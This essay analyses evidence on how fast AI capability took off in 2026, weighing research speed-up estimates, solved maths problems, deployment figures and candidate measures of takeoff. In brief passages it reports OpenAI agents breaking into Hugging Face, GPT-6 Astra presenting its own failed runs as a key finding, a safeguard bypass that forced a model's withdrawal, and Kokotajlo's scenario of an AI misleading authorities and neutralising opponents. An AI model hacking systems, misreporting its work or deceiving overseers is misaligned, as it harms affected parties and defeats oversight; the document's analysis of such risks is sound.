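Finally, good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Before AI helped much, steady hiring and growing computation made up for this. Faster progress uses up easy ideas faster, but the number of human researchers still grows at about the old rate, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of fast progress, the necessary increase in labour would be about tenfold, by which she means researchers doing everything ten times as fast, which would achieve more than having ten times as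 many researchers.

Small changes in the overall speed-up make a large difference to the result. The table applies her first two steps, assuming that algorithms previously accounted for 60% of progress. It leaves out the adjustment for harder ideas.

| Overall speed-up | Source of the figure | Speed-up in algorithms | Speed-up in labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Low figure that would not surprise METR | 1.5 | 2.3 |
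| 1.4 | METR's estimate with all developers | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 1.9 | METR's main AECI estimate | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 3 | High figure that would not surprise METR | 4.3 | 19 |

If AI is responsible for only 80% of the main estimate, the necessary speed-up in labour falls from 6.3 to about 5. The assumption that labour and experiments matter equally has a larger effect. The necessary speed-up is 3.7 if labour has a weight of 70% instead of 50%, and 21 if it has a weight of 30%.

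Experiments could also have had more computation than Cotra allows for, since METR ruled out faster growth only in training computation. If experiments had twice the expected computation, researchers would have needed only about three times the labour. All these calculations also assume that growth in effective compute sped up as much as growth on AECI, which would be wrong if Anthropic had mainly got better at training for the kinds of task in the index.

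Cotra notes that her figure fits reports from Anthropic's staff, who said in October that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, roughly double what they had said of Mythos 5 a few months earlier. However, these figures come from informal emoji polls, and METR treats them as very weak evidence. Staff may also be much faster at their own tasks while the company still has to wait for training runs to finish.

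Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a more specific reason to doubt Cotra's tenfold figure. It uses nearly the same definition as Cotra, under which a fourfold effect means that AI helps as much as if every employee could do four hours of work in one. Anthropic suggested that Mythos Preview had this effect, but the post considers that very unlikely. If the effect was smaller than fourfold, a tenfold effect by October would mean that AI's help had more than doubled in about half a year. That is possible, but Cotra's figure could also be too high.

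Code output is another rough check. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa infers from the amount of code Anthropic produces that AI has probably more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. A commenter replies that much of the extra code may test ideas that don't work out. If coding is half of a researcher's job, and each project needs a fixed amount of coding and other work, even instant coding could only double the number of projects. That limit would not apply if researchers could use extra code in place of other work.

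Despite these objections, it still holds that researchers have to speed up by more than progress does, as long as computation and experiments contribute to progress. The tenfold figure is much less certain, and anything from about twofold to twentyfold seems possible.

Cotra's point that ideas get harder to find is also relevant to whether the acceleration can last. If AI's help stopped growing tomorrow, progress would gradually slow towards its old rate, and people looking back would see a jump in level. The acceleration will last only if AI keeps becoming more useful to researchers, and Cotra thinks it will. She says that simply extrapolating this feedback leads to superintelligence within a year.

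Other forecasters changed their views in the same month. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi. Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. Before that, even the author with the earliest forecast had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

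These revisions are not independent evidence, because the AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate of how much AI is speeding up one company's research, and Todd used data from the same company. If those measurements are wrong, several forecasts will be wrong together.

### The predicted plateau

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) drew the opposite conclusion from earlier data, which covered the time horizons of 15 leading models, the last of them from November 2025. It fitted an S-curve where METR had fitted an exponential curve, and found that growth had already passed its steepest point on June 6, 2025.

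An S-curve of this kind is steepest halfway to its ceiling. The best models in mid-2025 had time horizons of about two hours, so this simple curve should level off at around four hours. That forecast failed within months. The following spring, METR estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon to be at least four times the predicted ceiling, and even the bottom of the 95% interval was more than twice the ceiling.

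The S-curve had fitted the earlier data very well, with an average squared error of 27 compared with 340 for METR's curve. But Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two figures are not directly comparable. They measured errors in time, whereas METR had fitted the logarithm of time. When errors are measured in minutes and squared, a 20-minute error on a 160-minute horizon counts a hundred times as much as a 2-minute error on a 4-minute horizon, although it is proportionally smaller. The fit therefore depended mostly on the last few models. The S-curve also had an extra adjustable number, and Ge and colleagues tested it on the same models they had used to fit it.

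Their more detailed model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic ability of language models and one for reasoning. If an AI system has three components and each doubles its contribution every year, total ability grows eightfold a year. Growth falls to fourfold when one component levels off, and to twofold when a second does. A series of separate breakthroughs can therefore look like one exponential trend, which will end if the breakthroughs stop.

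In this model, basic ability passed its steepest point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its steepest point on June 6, 2026. The models that Anthropic finished after that date show no slowdown on AECI, and METR thinks the company is now progressing faster than before. This is evidence against Ge and colleagues' model, but it covers only a few months and uses a different measure. They could also reply that AI's help with research is a new component with its own S-curve. That reply would make their theory hard to refute, though it may well be true. They wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. They considered continued exponential growth plausible too, and did not claim to know that a plateau was coming.

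### Open problems in mathematics

Progress in late 2026 looks most abrupt in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong author djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December, during a wave of AI results. The previous record for a whole year was four, and fewer than 32 were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined.

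Ranking problems by mentions is sensible because it stops anyone from choosing problems after seeing which ones AI could solve. The wave of AI results does not seem to come from a single technique. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, although some people thought that AI was mainly good at finding them.

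Whether this is a discontinuity depends on which past rate it is compared with. There were at most 31 solutions in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, or less than one a year. At that average rate, 32 more equal at least 35 years of progress. At the rate of the best single year, they equal eight years. The table compares these figures with Anthropic's progress on AECI.

| Advance | Time it took | Progress at the old rate | Lead over the trend |
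|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on AECI | 2 months | 6 to more than 8 months | 4 to more than 6 months |
| Anthropic's models on AECI, year to October 2026 | 1 year | 1.9 years (1.5 to 2.8) | 11 months (6 to 22) |
| Famous problems, at the average pace since 1992 | 6 months | At least 35 years | At least 34 years |
| Famous problems, at the pace of the best earlier year | 6 months | 8 years | 7.5 years |

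The average pace is the better baseline, since a record year is by definition unusual. Against that baseline, the number of famous problems solved shows a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition. Neither advance on AECI comes close to the ten years AI Impacts requires.

Smooth progress in ability could produce much of this contrast. Suppose 100 problems are equally hard, and an AI's chance of solving each follows the same S-shaped curve that the ECI uses. When its ability is five points below their difficulty, it can solve about one. If its ability then rises by a point every six months, the number it can solve goes from 1 to 2, 5, 12, 27 and 50. Ability rises steadily throughout, but 45 of the 50 solutions arrive in the last year and a half.

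Even this example is more gradual than what happened, because it never goes from fewer than five solutions to more than thirty within six months. To match it, the curve would have to be steeper or ability rise faster. A steeper curve is plausible for mathematics, because a long proof, like a 50-step task, needs every essential step to be right.

Test results support the idea that ability was building up beforehand. Progress on Epoch AI's index of several mathematics tests had already sped up with the reasoning models of 2024. People who followed those tests could have expected AI to start solving open problems eventually, but they could hardly have predicted that it would solve 32 famous ones in half a year.

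Effort may also have risen suddenly. AI companies can run their strongest unreleased models on a well-known problem and pay for many attempts, but they had little reason to do so while success was very unlikely. Once the first famous problems were solved, the others became much more attractive targets. If effort did jump, the count would exaggerate the change in ability.

The next few years should help distinguish these explanations. If AI has crossed a threshold and is working through a backlog of problems that were just out of reach, it should solve problems more slowly once the backlog is cleared, even if its ability keeps rising steadily. If its ability is accelerating, it should keep solving harder problems at a similar rate or faster.

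## What deployment figures show

No human-level system exists yet, so nobody knows whether one would take up the world's computing hardware within days. But companies have released better models every few months since 2023. If each new model suddenly increased the amount of AI at work, the figures for revenue, users and hardware should show jumps. Most of these figures show fast but fairly smooth growth. The main exception is the use of AI inside AI companies, which has risen so steeply that the few data points available could fit either a jump or exponential growth.

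### Revenue

In Todd's figures, revenue growth at frontier companies has sped up every year, from 3.2-fold in 2024 to an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total, because its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI's grew three- to fourfold.

Total revenue can grow at an increasing rate even when each company's growth rate is constant. Suppose one company earns $10 billion and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold every year. Together they earn $11 billion in the first year, then $40 billion, $190 billion and $1,270 billion. Their combined annual growth rises from 3.6-fold to 4.8-fold to 6.7-fold.

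Anthropic's growth did speed up in the first three months of 2026, when its revenue tripled, equivalent to growing 81-fold in a year. Tripling usually takes the company nearly six months, so it ended the quarter less than three months ahead of its trend. Todd doubted that this pace could last, because Anthropic did not have enough chips to serve so many customers.

By October, Anthropic was earning at a rate of $65 billion a year and OpenAI $40 billion, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If both companies returned to their older growth rates, their combined revenue would still grow about 7.5-fold over the following year. That growth would require many more chips, higher prices or models that are much cheaper to run.

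### Chips, users and tokens

The supply of chips has grown more steadily than revenue. By January 2026 the world's AI chips had the computing power of 15 million Nvidia H100s, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that they needed about twice as much electricity as New York City. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. That surge, which followed the release of ChatGPT, is the closest thing to a sudden jump in the hardware figures.

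The capacity to run agents grew faster, 4.6-fold in a year, but a new generation of chips explains much of the difference. In Epoch AI's model, one Nvidia GB300 chip can serve eight times as many agents as the older H200, while the next generation should improve on the GB300 by a factor of only 2.2. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that Epoch AI therefore expects slower growth. The gain from the new chips looks like a one-off, spread over a year or so.

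Rental prices are evidence against a large stock of idle hardware. The price of renting a chip had been falling by about 30% a year, but Todd found that it rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. If many machines had been idle, their owners would have competed to rent them out, which should have kept the price low.

The number of users has risen without a clear jump. ChatGPT had fewer than 400 million weekly users in January 2025 and nearly 800 million later that year. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) describes this growth as roughly on trend. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce as daily adoption hits record* (2026) reports a Gallup poll that found half of American workers used AI at work in early 2026, up from 21% in mid-2023, but only 13% used it every day.

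The figures showing the steepest token growth come from inside OpenAI. Agents' output for the typical research employee there rose 124-fold between December and late summer, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*. That is about seven doublings in eight or nine months.

The table includes survey results from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

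| Measure | Figures | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of frontier companies | Growth of 3.2-fold, 4.7-fold, then 8-fold a year | Acceleration, largely because Anthropic's share grew |
| American adults who have used ChatGPT | 18%, 23%, 34% and 44% from 2023 to 2026 | Fairly steady rise, though Pew changed its question in 2026 |
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | Surge in 2023, then about 2.5-fold a year | Steady exponential since 2024 |
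| Capacity to run agents | 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 | Temporary burst from new chips |
| Agent output per typical OpenAI research employee | 124-fold in eight or nine months | Very steep, but two points cannot show whether there was a step |

### Use inside AI companies

Before June 2026, OpenAI's research agents ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of continuous running. In a later series, daily use per researcher rose from 0.5 agent-workdays in May to 5.7 in October, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Use doubled about every six weeks over that period.

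Spending also rose quickly. At list prices, the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. The top tenth of researchers each used at least $23,000 a day in October. Spending can rise when researchers switch to a more expensive model, so the hours better measure how much the agents ran.

Even the number of hours agents work is a poor measure of how much useful work they do. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. With 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, a day of an agent's work would be worth only about a tenth of a researcher's day. This is a rough inference from a hypothetical question,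 but it fits Finnveden's expectation that large numbers of mediocre AIs would come first.

So far, the surge in use has not brought a similar surge in capability. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the frontier since late 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on OpenAI's data, gives both figures. However, most of the growth in use came too late to affect many finished models.

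OpenAI estimates that between March and October the agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run models. OpenAI warns that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate, so the improvement may not come only from better models.

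### Why a release can look like a jump

AI companies often use their strongest models internally before they sell them. If this delay is constant, publicly available models follow the same trend a little later, but a change in the delay causes a jump in the public trend.

Suppose a company's best internal model gains one point a month on some index, and the company normally releases each model two months after building it. Safety concerns then lead it to release nothing for six months, after which it releases its newest model without the usual delay. The best model available to customers improves by eight points in a day. By AI Impacts' formula, this is only two months ahead of trend, because the release skipped the usual two-month delay. But anyone who had watched only the public models would have seen no progress for six months and then a sudden jump.

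Public access can also change sharply while the models stay the same. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it described as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use. Zvi recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the US government forced the company to withdraw it three days later, after learning of a way around its safeguards. The best publicly available AI improved and then got worse within a week.

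How quickly a new model can spread also depends on how quickly hardware can switch to it. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that switching takes days. On August 7 the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research systems because of early evidence that it might be dangerously good at hacking. Over the following week, the computation used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so the total hardly changed.

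This supports part of the argument for a jump in hardware use. A company that already has the machines can move them from one kind of model to another within a week. But the machines were in use before and after the switch, so it changed which models they ran without increasing the amount of hardware in use.

### Whether real work lags behind the tests

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses figures from inside companies to argue that forecasts based on tests greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR time horizons are about six hours for Google (41 times as long) and nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long).

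Some of this gap comes from whose time the two sources use. METR's task lengths are based on how long generally skilled programmers take, and Naam accepts that a specialist might finish the same task up to ten times as fast. If the companies' figures assume a specialist, a tenfold correction would reduce the gaps to about fourfold and threefold. METR also timed people on many of its tasks, while OpenAI estimates how long its researchers' tasks would have taken.

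METR's task set is fairly stable, but researchers choose what to give an agent and can choose harder work as agents improve. Their agents' success rate may therefore stay the same even as the agents get much better. An agent that needs one hint also counts as failing to work unaided, although it may still have saved its user most of a day. In OpenAI's September data, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

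Naam also argues that real-world ability is growing much more slowly than the tests imply, so the gap is widening. That conclusion depends heavily on the success rate he chose. METR's formula gives rough task lengths from OpenAI's two unaided success rates, if the two groups of tasks count as three-hour and six-hour tasks:

| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Growth |
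|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 80% row extrapolates the curve far beyond the tasks it was fitted to, although its October value is close to Naam's 16 minutes. The 50% row implies growth of about fivefold a year, which is slower than the recent trend in METR's time horizons but not slow. Naam therefore seems right that AI is much less reliable at work than its test results suggest. His evidence for slow progress is weaker, since agents improved considerably at longer tasks.

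Epoch AI tried a more direct comparison by giving AI models its own work. The first round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI sets for its staff. A person still had to correct any work that scored below 100%. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

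*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models in the November round. None met the staff standard, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. A top ECI score therefore does not mean that a model's work is good enough to use without correction.

Despite these results, AI does some of Epoch AI's work. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from the trial because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing tasks once AI can do them makes the remaining set harder, so the average score understates progress. The chart-making task also shows how a threshold can cause a sudden change in one task while the total amount of automated work rises gradually.

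The Remote Labor Index shows a similar rise across a wider range of jobs. AI agents attempt real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and videos, and human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent's pass rate rose from 2.5% when the test came out to 15.8% with Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Better software around the models accounts for some of the gain.

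### What slows AI's spread

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain slow adoption in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Adoption can take decades even when invention is fast. For instance, factories gained little from electric motors until owners reorganised the factories around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

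In Anthropic's data, actual use of AI falls far short of possible use. Language models could in theory make 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs at least twice as fast, but people were using Claude for only 33%. In legal work the figures were nearly 90% and about 20%. Anthropic expects actual use to catch up. Romero (2026), in *Anthropic's New AI Report Accidentally Reveals an Industry-Sized Weak Spot*, thinks the gap may instead show that AI is less capable than the theoretical figures suggest. Epoch AI's trial gives him some support, because work that needs careful correction may not save much time.

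Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* gives a reason AI might remain weak in many professions. A robot can learn to walk in a simulation because the floor stays still, but it struggles to learn hammering that way because the simulation has to get all the forces right. The article argues that white-collar work has a similar problem. This would be a limit on capability, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor mostly describe limits on adoption. Employers might quickly adopt a system that overcame the limit on capability, so deployment figures could jump.

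Long waits for equipment and public opposition also slow the expansion of hardware. AI Central's *Unforeseen Consequences* (2026) reports that electrical transformers can take up to five years to arrive, and that 75 data-centre projects worth $130 billion stalled in the first quarter of 2026. New York paused construction in July, and on November 3 voters backed limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballots, according to Heffernan (2026), in *The Week Ahead on Wall Street*. Limits on using AI could create a hardware overhang, but limits on building data centres reduce the number of machines a new system could take over.

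The 2026 figures only partly fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account. Half of American workers had used AI within about three and a half years of ChatGPT's release, so first use has spread quickly. Regular use has spread more slowly, and most professions have changed much less than programming has.

AI companies face few of the obstacles that slow adoption at a hospital or a law firm, and they are the exception that matters most for takeoff. Their researchers already work mainly with software, understand the models well, and can use a new one before it goes on sale. This helps explain how agent use at OpenAI could grow elevenfold in five months. If a human-level system did cause a jump in deployment, it would probably happen at AI companies first, and the public might not see it until later.

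## Which measures to use for judging takeoff speed

The best-known test of takeoff speed uses gross world product. Under Christiano's definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. The world economy normally grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years.

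A takeoff that counts as slow could still feel very fast. Suppose the growth rate starts at 3% and doubles every year, to 6%, 12%, 24%, 48% and 96%. Output more than doubles over the four years ending with the 48% year, so the takeoff is slow by definition. Yet within five years the economy goes from ordinary growth to almost doubling annually. If the growth rate instead quadruples every year, to 12%, 48% and 192%, output grows by only 76% in the four years before the final year, and the takeoff counts as fast.

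World output has advantages as a measure. It covers almost everything people buy, so an AI that excels at a few tests cannot change it much. Governments plan taxes and spending around national output, which gives many people a reason to check the figures. Estimates also go back thousands of years, much further than any AI test.

### What could happen before output grows

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-founded the AI Futures Project, made the main case against using GDP in his 2020 *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. He cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Both this point and faster economic growth would result from AI's abilities, but they might result from different abilities and after different delays, so anyone who expects them to arrive together has to explain why.

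Economic growth could easily speed up only after AI has become dangerous. Speeding up the whole economy means designing new products, building factories and competing with established companies, which may take years. AI also has to be cheaper than workers before it can take over most jobs, whereas a system that guides a political faction might be worth running at a million dollars a day. A dangerous AI might not need to seize power openly if it could persuade the authorities that the people warning about it were paranoid. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI off the market, so that it hardly affected economic output.

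Kokotajlo's main precedent is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, while world output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Christiano has compared slow takeoff to an Industrial Revolution 10 to 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo answers that, on this analogy, the decisive struggles could be over before growth starts to accelerate.

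He does not claim that the point of no return will come first, and he admits that other analogies might suggest otherwise. But an incident in July 2026 supports his view that output is a poor warning sign. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, when the leading AI companies' yearly revenue was about a thousandth of world output. The break-in was serious, though nowhere near a point of no return, and no one could have predicted it from economic statistics.

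Kokotajlo would instead call takeoff slow to the extent that, before the point of no return, smaller failures give people a chance to learn, the important AI systems differ from one another, many people worry about the risk, several groups have advanced AI, and the world is already changing in strange ways. By these standards, takeoff looked fairly slow in late 2026. Hacking incidents had given warning, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive for a voluntary slowdown. But nobody can tell how close the point of no return is, so nobody knows whether this is the period that matters.

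The same takeoff can be fast by one definition and slow by the other. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, people have years of warning from profitable but weaker AI, then economic growth goes from 3% to 300% a year without stopping at 30%. In another, a government suddenly builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It neutralises its opponents quickly but is too expensive to transform the economy, so output still takes four years to double the first time.

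Christiano's definition gives people who disagree about takeoff something definite to forecast, even if output accelerates too late to serve as a warning. This is a better defense of the definition than the argument that output should accelerate before any system can seize power, because weaker predecessors would already have earned enormous sums. That argument holds if Christiano is right about competition, but then the measure relies on the claim it was supposed to test.

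### Cheap goods count for less

World output also depends on how statisticians add up different goods. They usually weight each good's growth by its share of spending, so a good that becomes very cheap can lose almost all its influence on the total.

Suppose one good makes up a tenth of all spending. Every year people buy twice as much of it and its price falls by three quarters, so spending on it halves, while everything else stays the same. After ten years people are buying 1,024 times as much of it. An index of total output that uses each year's starting shares of spending as weights has risen by only 22%, while one that uses the first year's prices throughout is 103 times as high.

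Official figures mostly update their weights, so they would behave more like the first index if AI made software or legal advice nearly free. Research inside AI companies is even harder to measure. National accounts generally value a company's in-house research at its cost, so if AI made that research ten times as productive for the same money, measured output would not change until the results reached customers.

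The shrinking weights are partly justified. People with a thousand times as much legal advice are not a thousand times better off, and they may still be short of houses and nurses. If those shortages hold the economy back, the modest growth figure correctly reflects that AI has not yet transformed most people's lives. But it is a very poor measure of what AI could do.

### Measuring automation more directly

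For most purposes, a good measure of takeoff speed should change before the events that matter and be visible to people outside the AI companies. It should be hard for developers to game and should not jump for trivial reasons. It also has to track what its user cares about.

Davidson's measure is the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do them all. He gave about a 25% chance that this would take less than a year. Slow adoption does not delay either milestone, because both concern what AI could do. But outsiders would struggle to agree on when the first was reached. Anthropic thinks language models could speed up 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, while the best agent succeeded on only 15.8% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Depending on which figure they relied on, people could say that takeoff began long ago or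 that it hadn't started.

Revenue is easier to observe and harder to fake. It also moves earlier than world output, since customers pay for AI long before it transforms the economy. However, if a company halves its prices and sells twice as much, its revenue stays the same while its systems do twice the work. Revenue also leaves out AI that companies keep for themselves, so it can jump when they release a model.

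The share of AI research that AI does is a closer measure of the feedback loop that worries people. According to Infobae, Claude has led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development since August 2026 and taken part in more than 90%. The share therefore depends heavily on what counts as automation. Even if Claude did its 26% instantly, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast, because people would still have to do the rest.

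Anthropic calculates the share by sorting the work into 378 categories, weighting them by staff time and rating how far AI has automated each one. Tadepalli notes that the company has published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings. Weighting by staff time can also cause the same problem as weighting by spending. Suppose staff spend half their time on coding and AI then takes it over completely. AI has automated half the work under the old weights, but coding has no weight under new ones because staff no longer spend time on it.

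### Test scores and prediction error

Capability indices move earlier than economic measures, and outsiders can calculate them for released models. But their units are partly arbitrary. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) finds this problem in every measure of AI ability and compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same gain in intelligence as going from 115 to 130.

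Agreement between two measures may add little evidence that progress has sped up. The ECI and METR's time horizons both began rising faster in 2024, but Lewis points out that people design tests with current models in mind, so both measures could be distorted in the same way. This is a good reason not to count them as independent evidence, though it does not show that the acceleration was false.

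The index of one company's models can also jump for ordinary reasons. Todd notes that Anthropic had been behind on the ECI before Mythos Preview, so part of its jump may have been catching up. Time horizons are noisier still. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon of 12 hours was twice that of the previous leader, released two months earlier. METR's interval for the estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent doubling might have been noise.

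In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an alternative called pretraining loss. It measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, before developers use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and act as an assistant:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

A model that always gives the right token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69; at 60%, the loss is 0.51. Pachocki suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only once they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

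OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI's internal capability index shows no acceleration close to that size. The ratio is so large partly because the earlier rate was close to zero. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, says that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss, though they were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning models.

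The curve may also be unreliable. Toby Ord worries that its shape is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of text. Zvi doubts that this explains the acceleration. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so loss also depends on how a model divides text into tokens, which makes it difficult to compare across companies.

In December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied to Pachocki by publishing the company's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but a flawed basis for a limit. His comparison of OpenAI's models, which IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports in Chinese, shows why:

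| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Reinforcement learning made o3 far more capable than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the stronger o3. Kaplan also warns that a measure becomes easier to manipulate once people use it as a target, and that companies might rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to optimize for scores. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds Anthropic's further concern that companies could use a pause in pretraining to find better training methods.

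Training computation has similar weaknesses as a regulatory threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says outsiders have overestimated how well it tracks the frontier, because much recent progress came from better algorithms. In IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, he says a legal threshold of 10^26 operations left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. That would cover more models, but if algorithms keep improving, it will eventually miss dangerous ones too.

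### Speeding up AI research

Anthropic's July 2026 safety policy uses the pace of progress itself as its measure, setting the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at twice the earlier rate if AI is plausibly the cause. This measure is more closely related than loss or revenue to the danger that AI will improve faster than people can make it safe. Requiring only a plausible link to AI is sensible because nobody can rerun a year of research without AI to see the difference.

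The threshold is hard to apply, however. METR's estimate of 1.9 times the old rate is just below it, but the interval extends well above it. Zvi quotes Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic seems to have crossed it already. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, as METR guesses, AI alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.7 times the old rate. Anthropic could therefore still be below the threshold if AI has to cause the whole doubling.

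A threshold based on a company's own past also treats companies unequally. One that used to be slow could cross it by reaching an ordinary pace, while one that had always been fast might never cross it. Detecting a doubling also takes time. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, it sometimes took three months, by which point the company would have made as much progress as it used to make in six.

Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public tests cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. McCandlish makes the same point in the post that ETV Bharat reproduces. This is a strong argument for giving independent evaluators access to that evidence, but when a company redacts what they publish, the public has to trust the evaluators' conclusions.

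### Why the slower kind of progress matters

Even with an accurate measure of research automation, people could misjudge whether AI progress will keep accelerating. Tadepalli modelled a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress speeds itself up indefinitely without extra computers or researchers. In the model, this requires AI to improve in both capability (the share of research tasks it can do) and efficiency (the research it produces per unit of computation on those tasks).

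Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough computers to run AI equivalent to another 1,000. If AI learns to do more tasks but becomes no more efficient, the company never has more than 2,000 researchers' worth of labour. If AI instead becomes extremely efficient but can do only half of the tasks, people still have to do the other half. Under Tadepalli's central assumptions, the company can then never do more than about six times as much research as the 1,000 researchers could do without AI.

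Because ideas get harder to find, Tadepalli also estimates how many times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles:

return on efficiency = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07

At these continuous growth rates, efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year and research effort about 2.4-fold. The corresponding return on capability is 3.45, mostly because time horizons have grown so quickly. Both returns must be above 1 for an explosion, and the lower one determines how fast progress accelerates.

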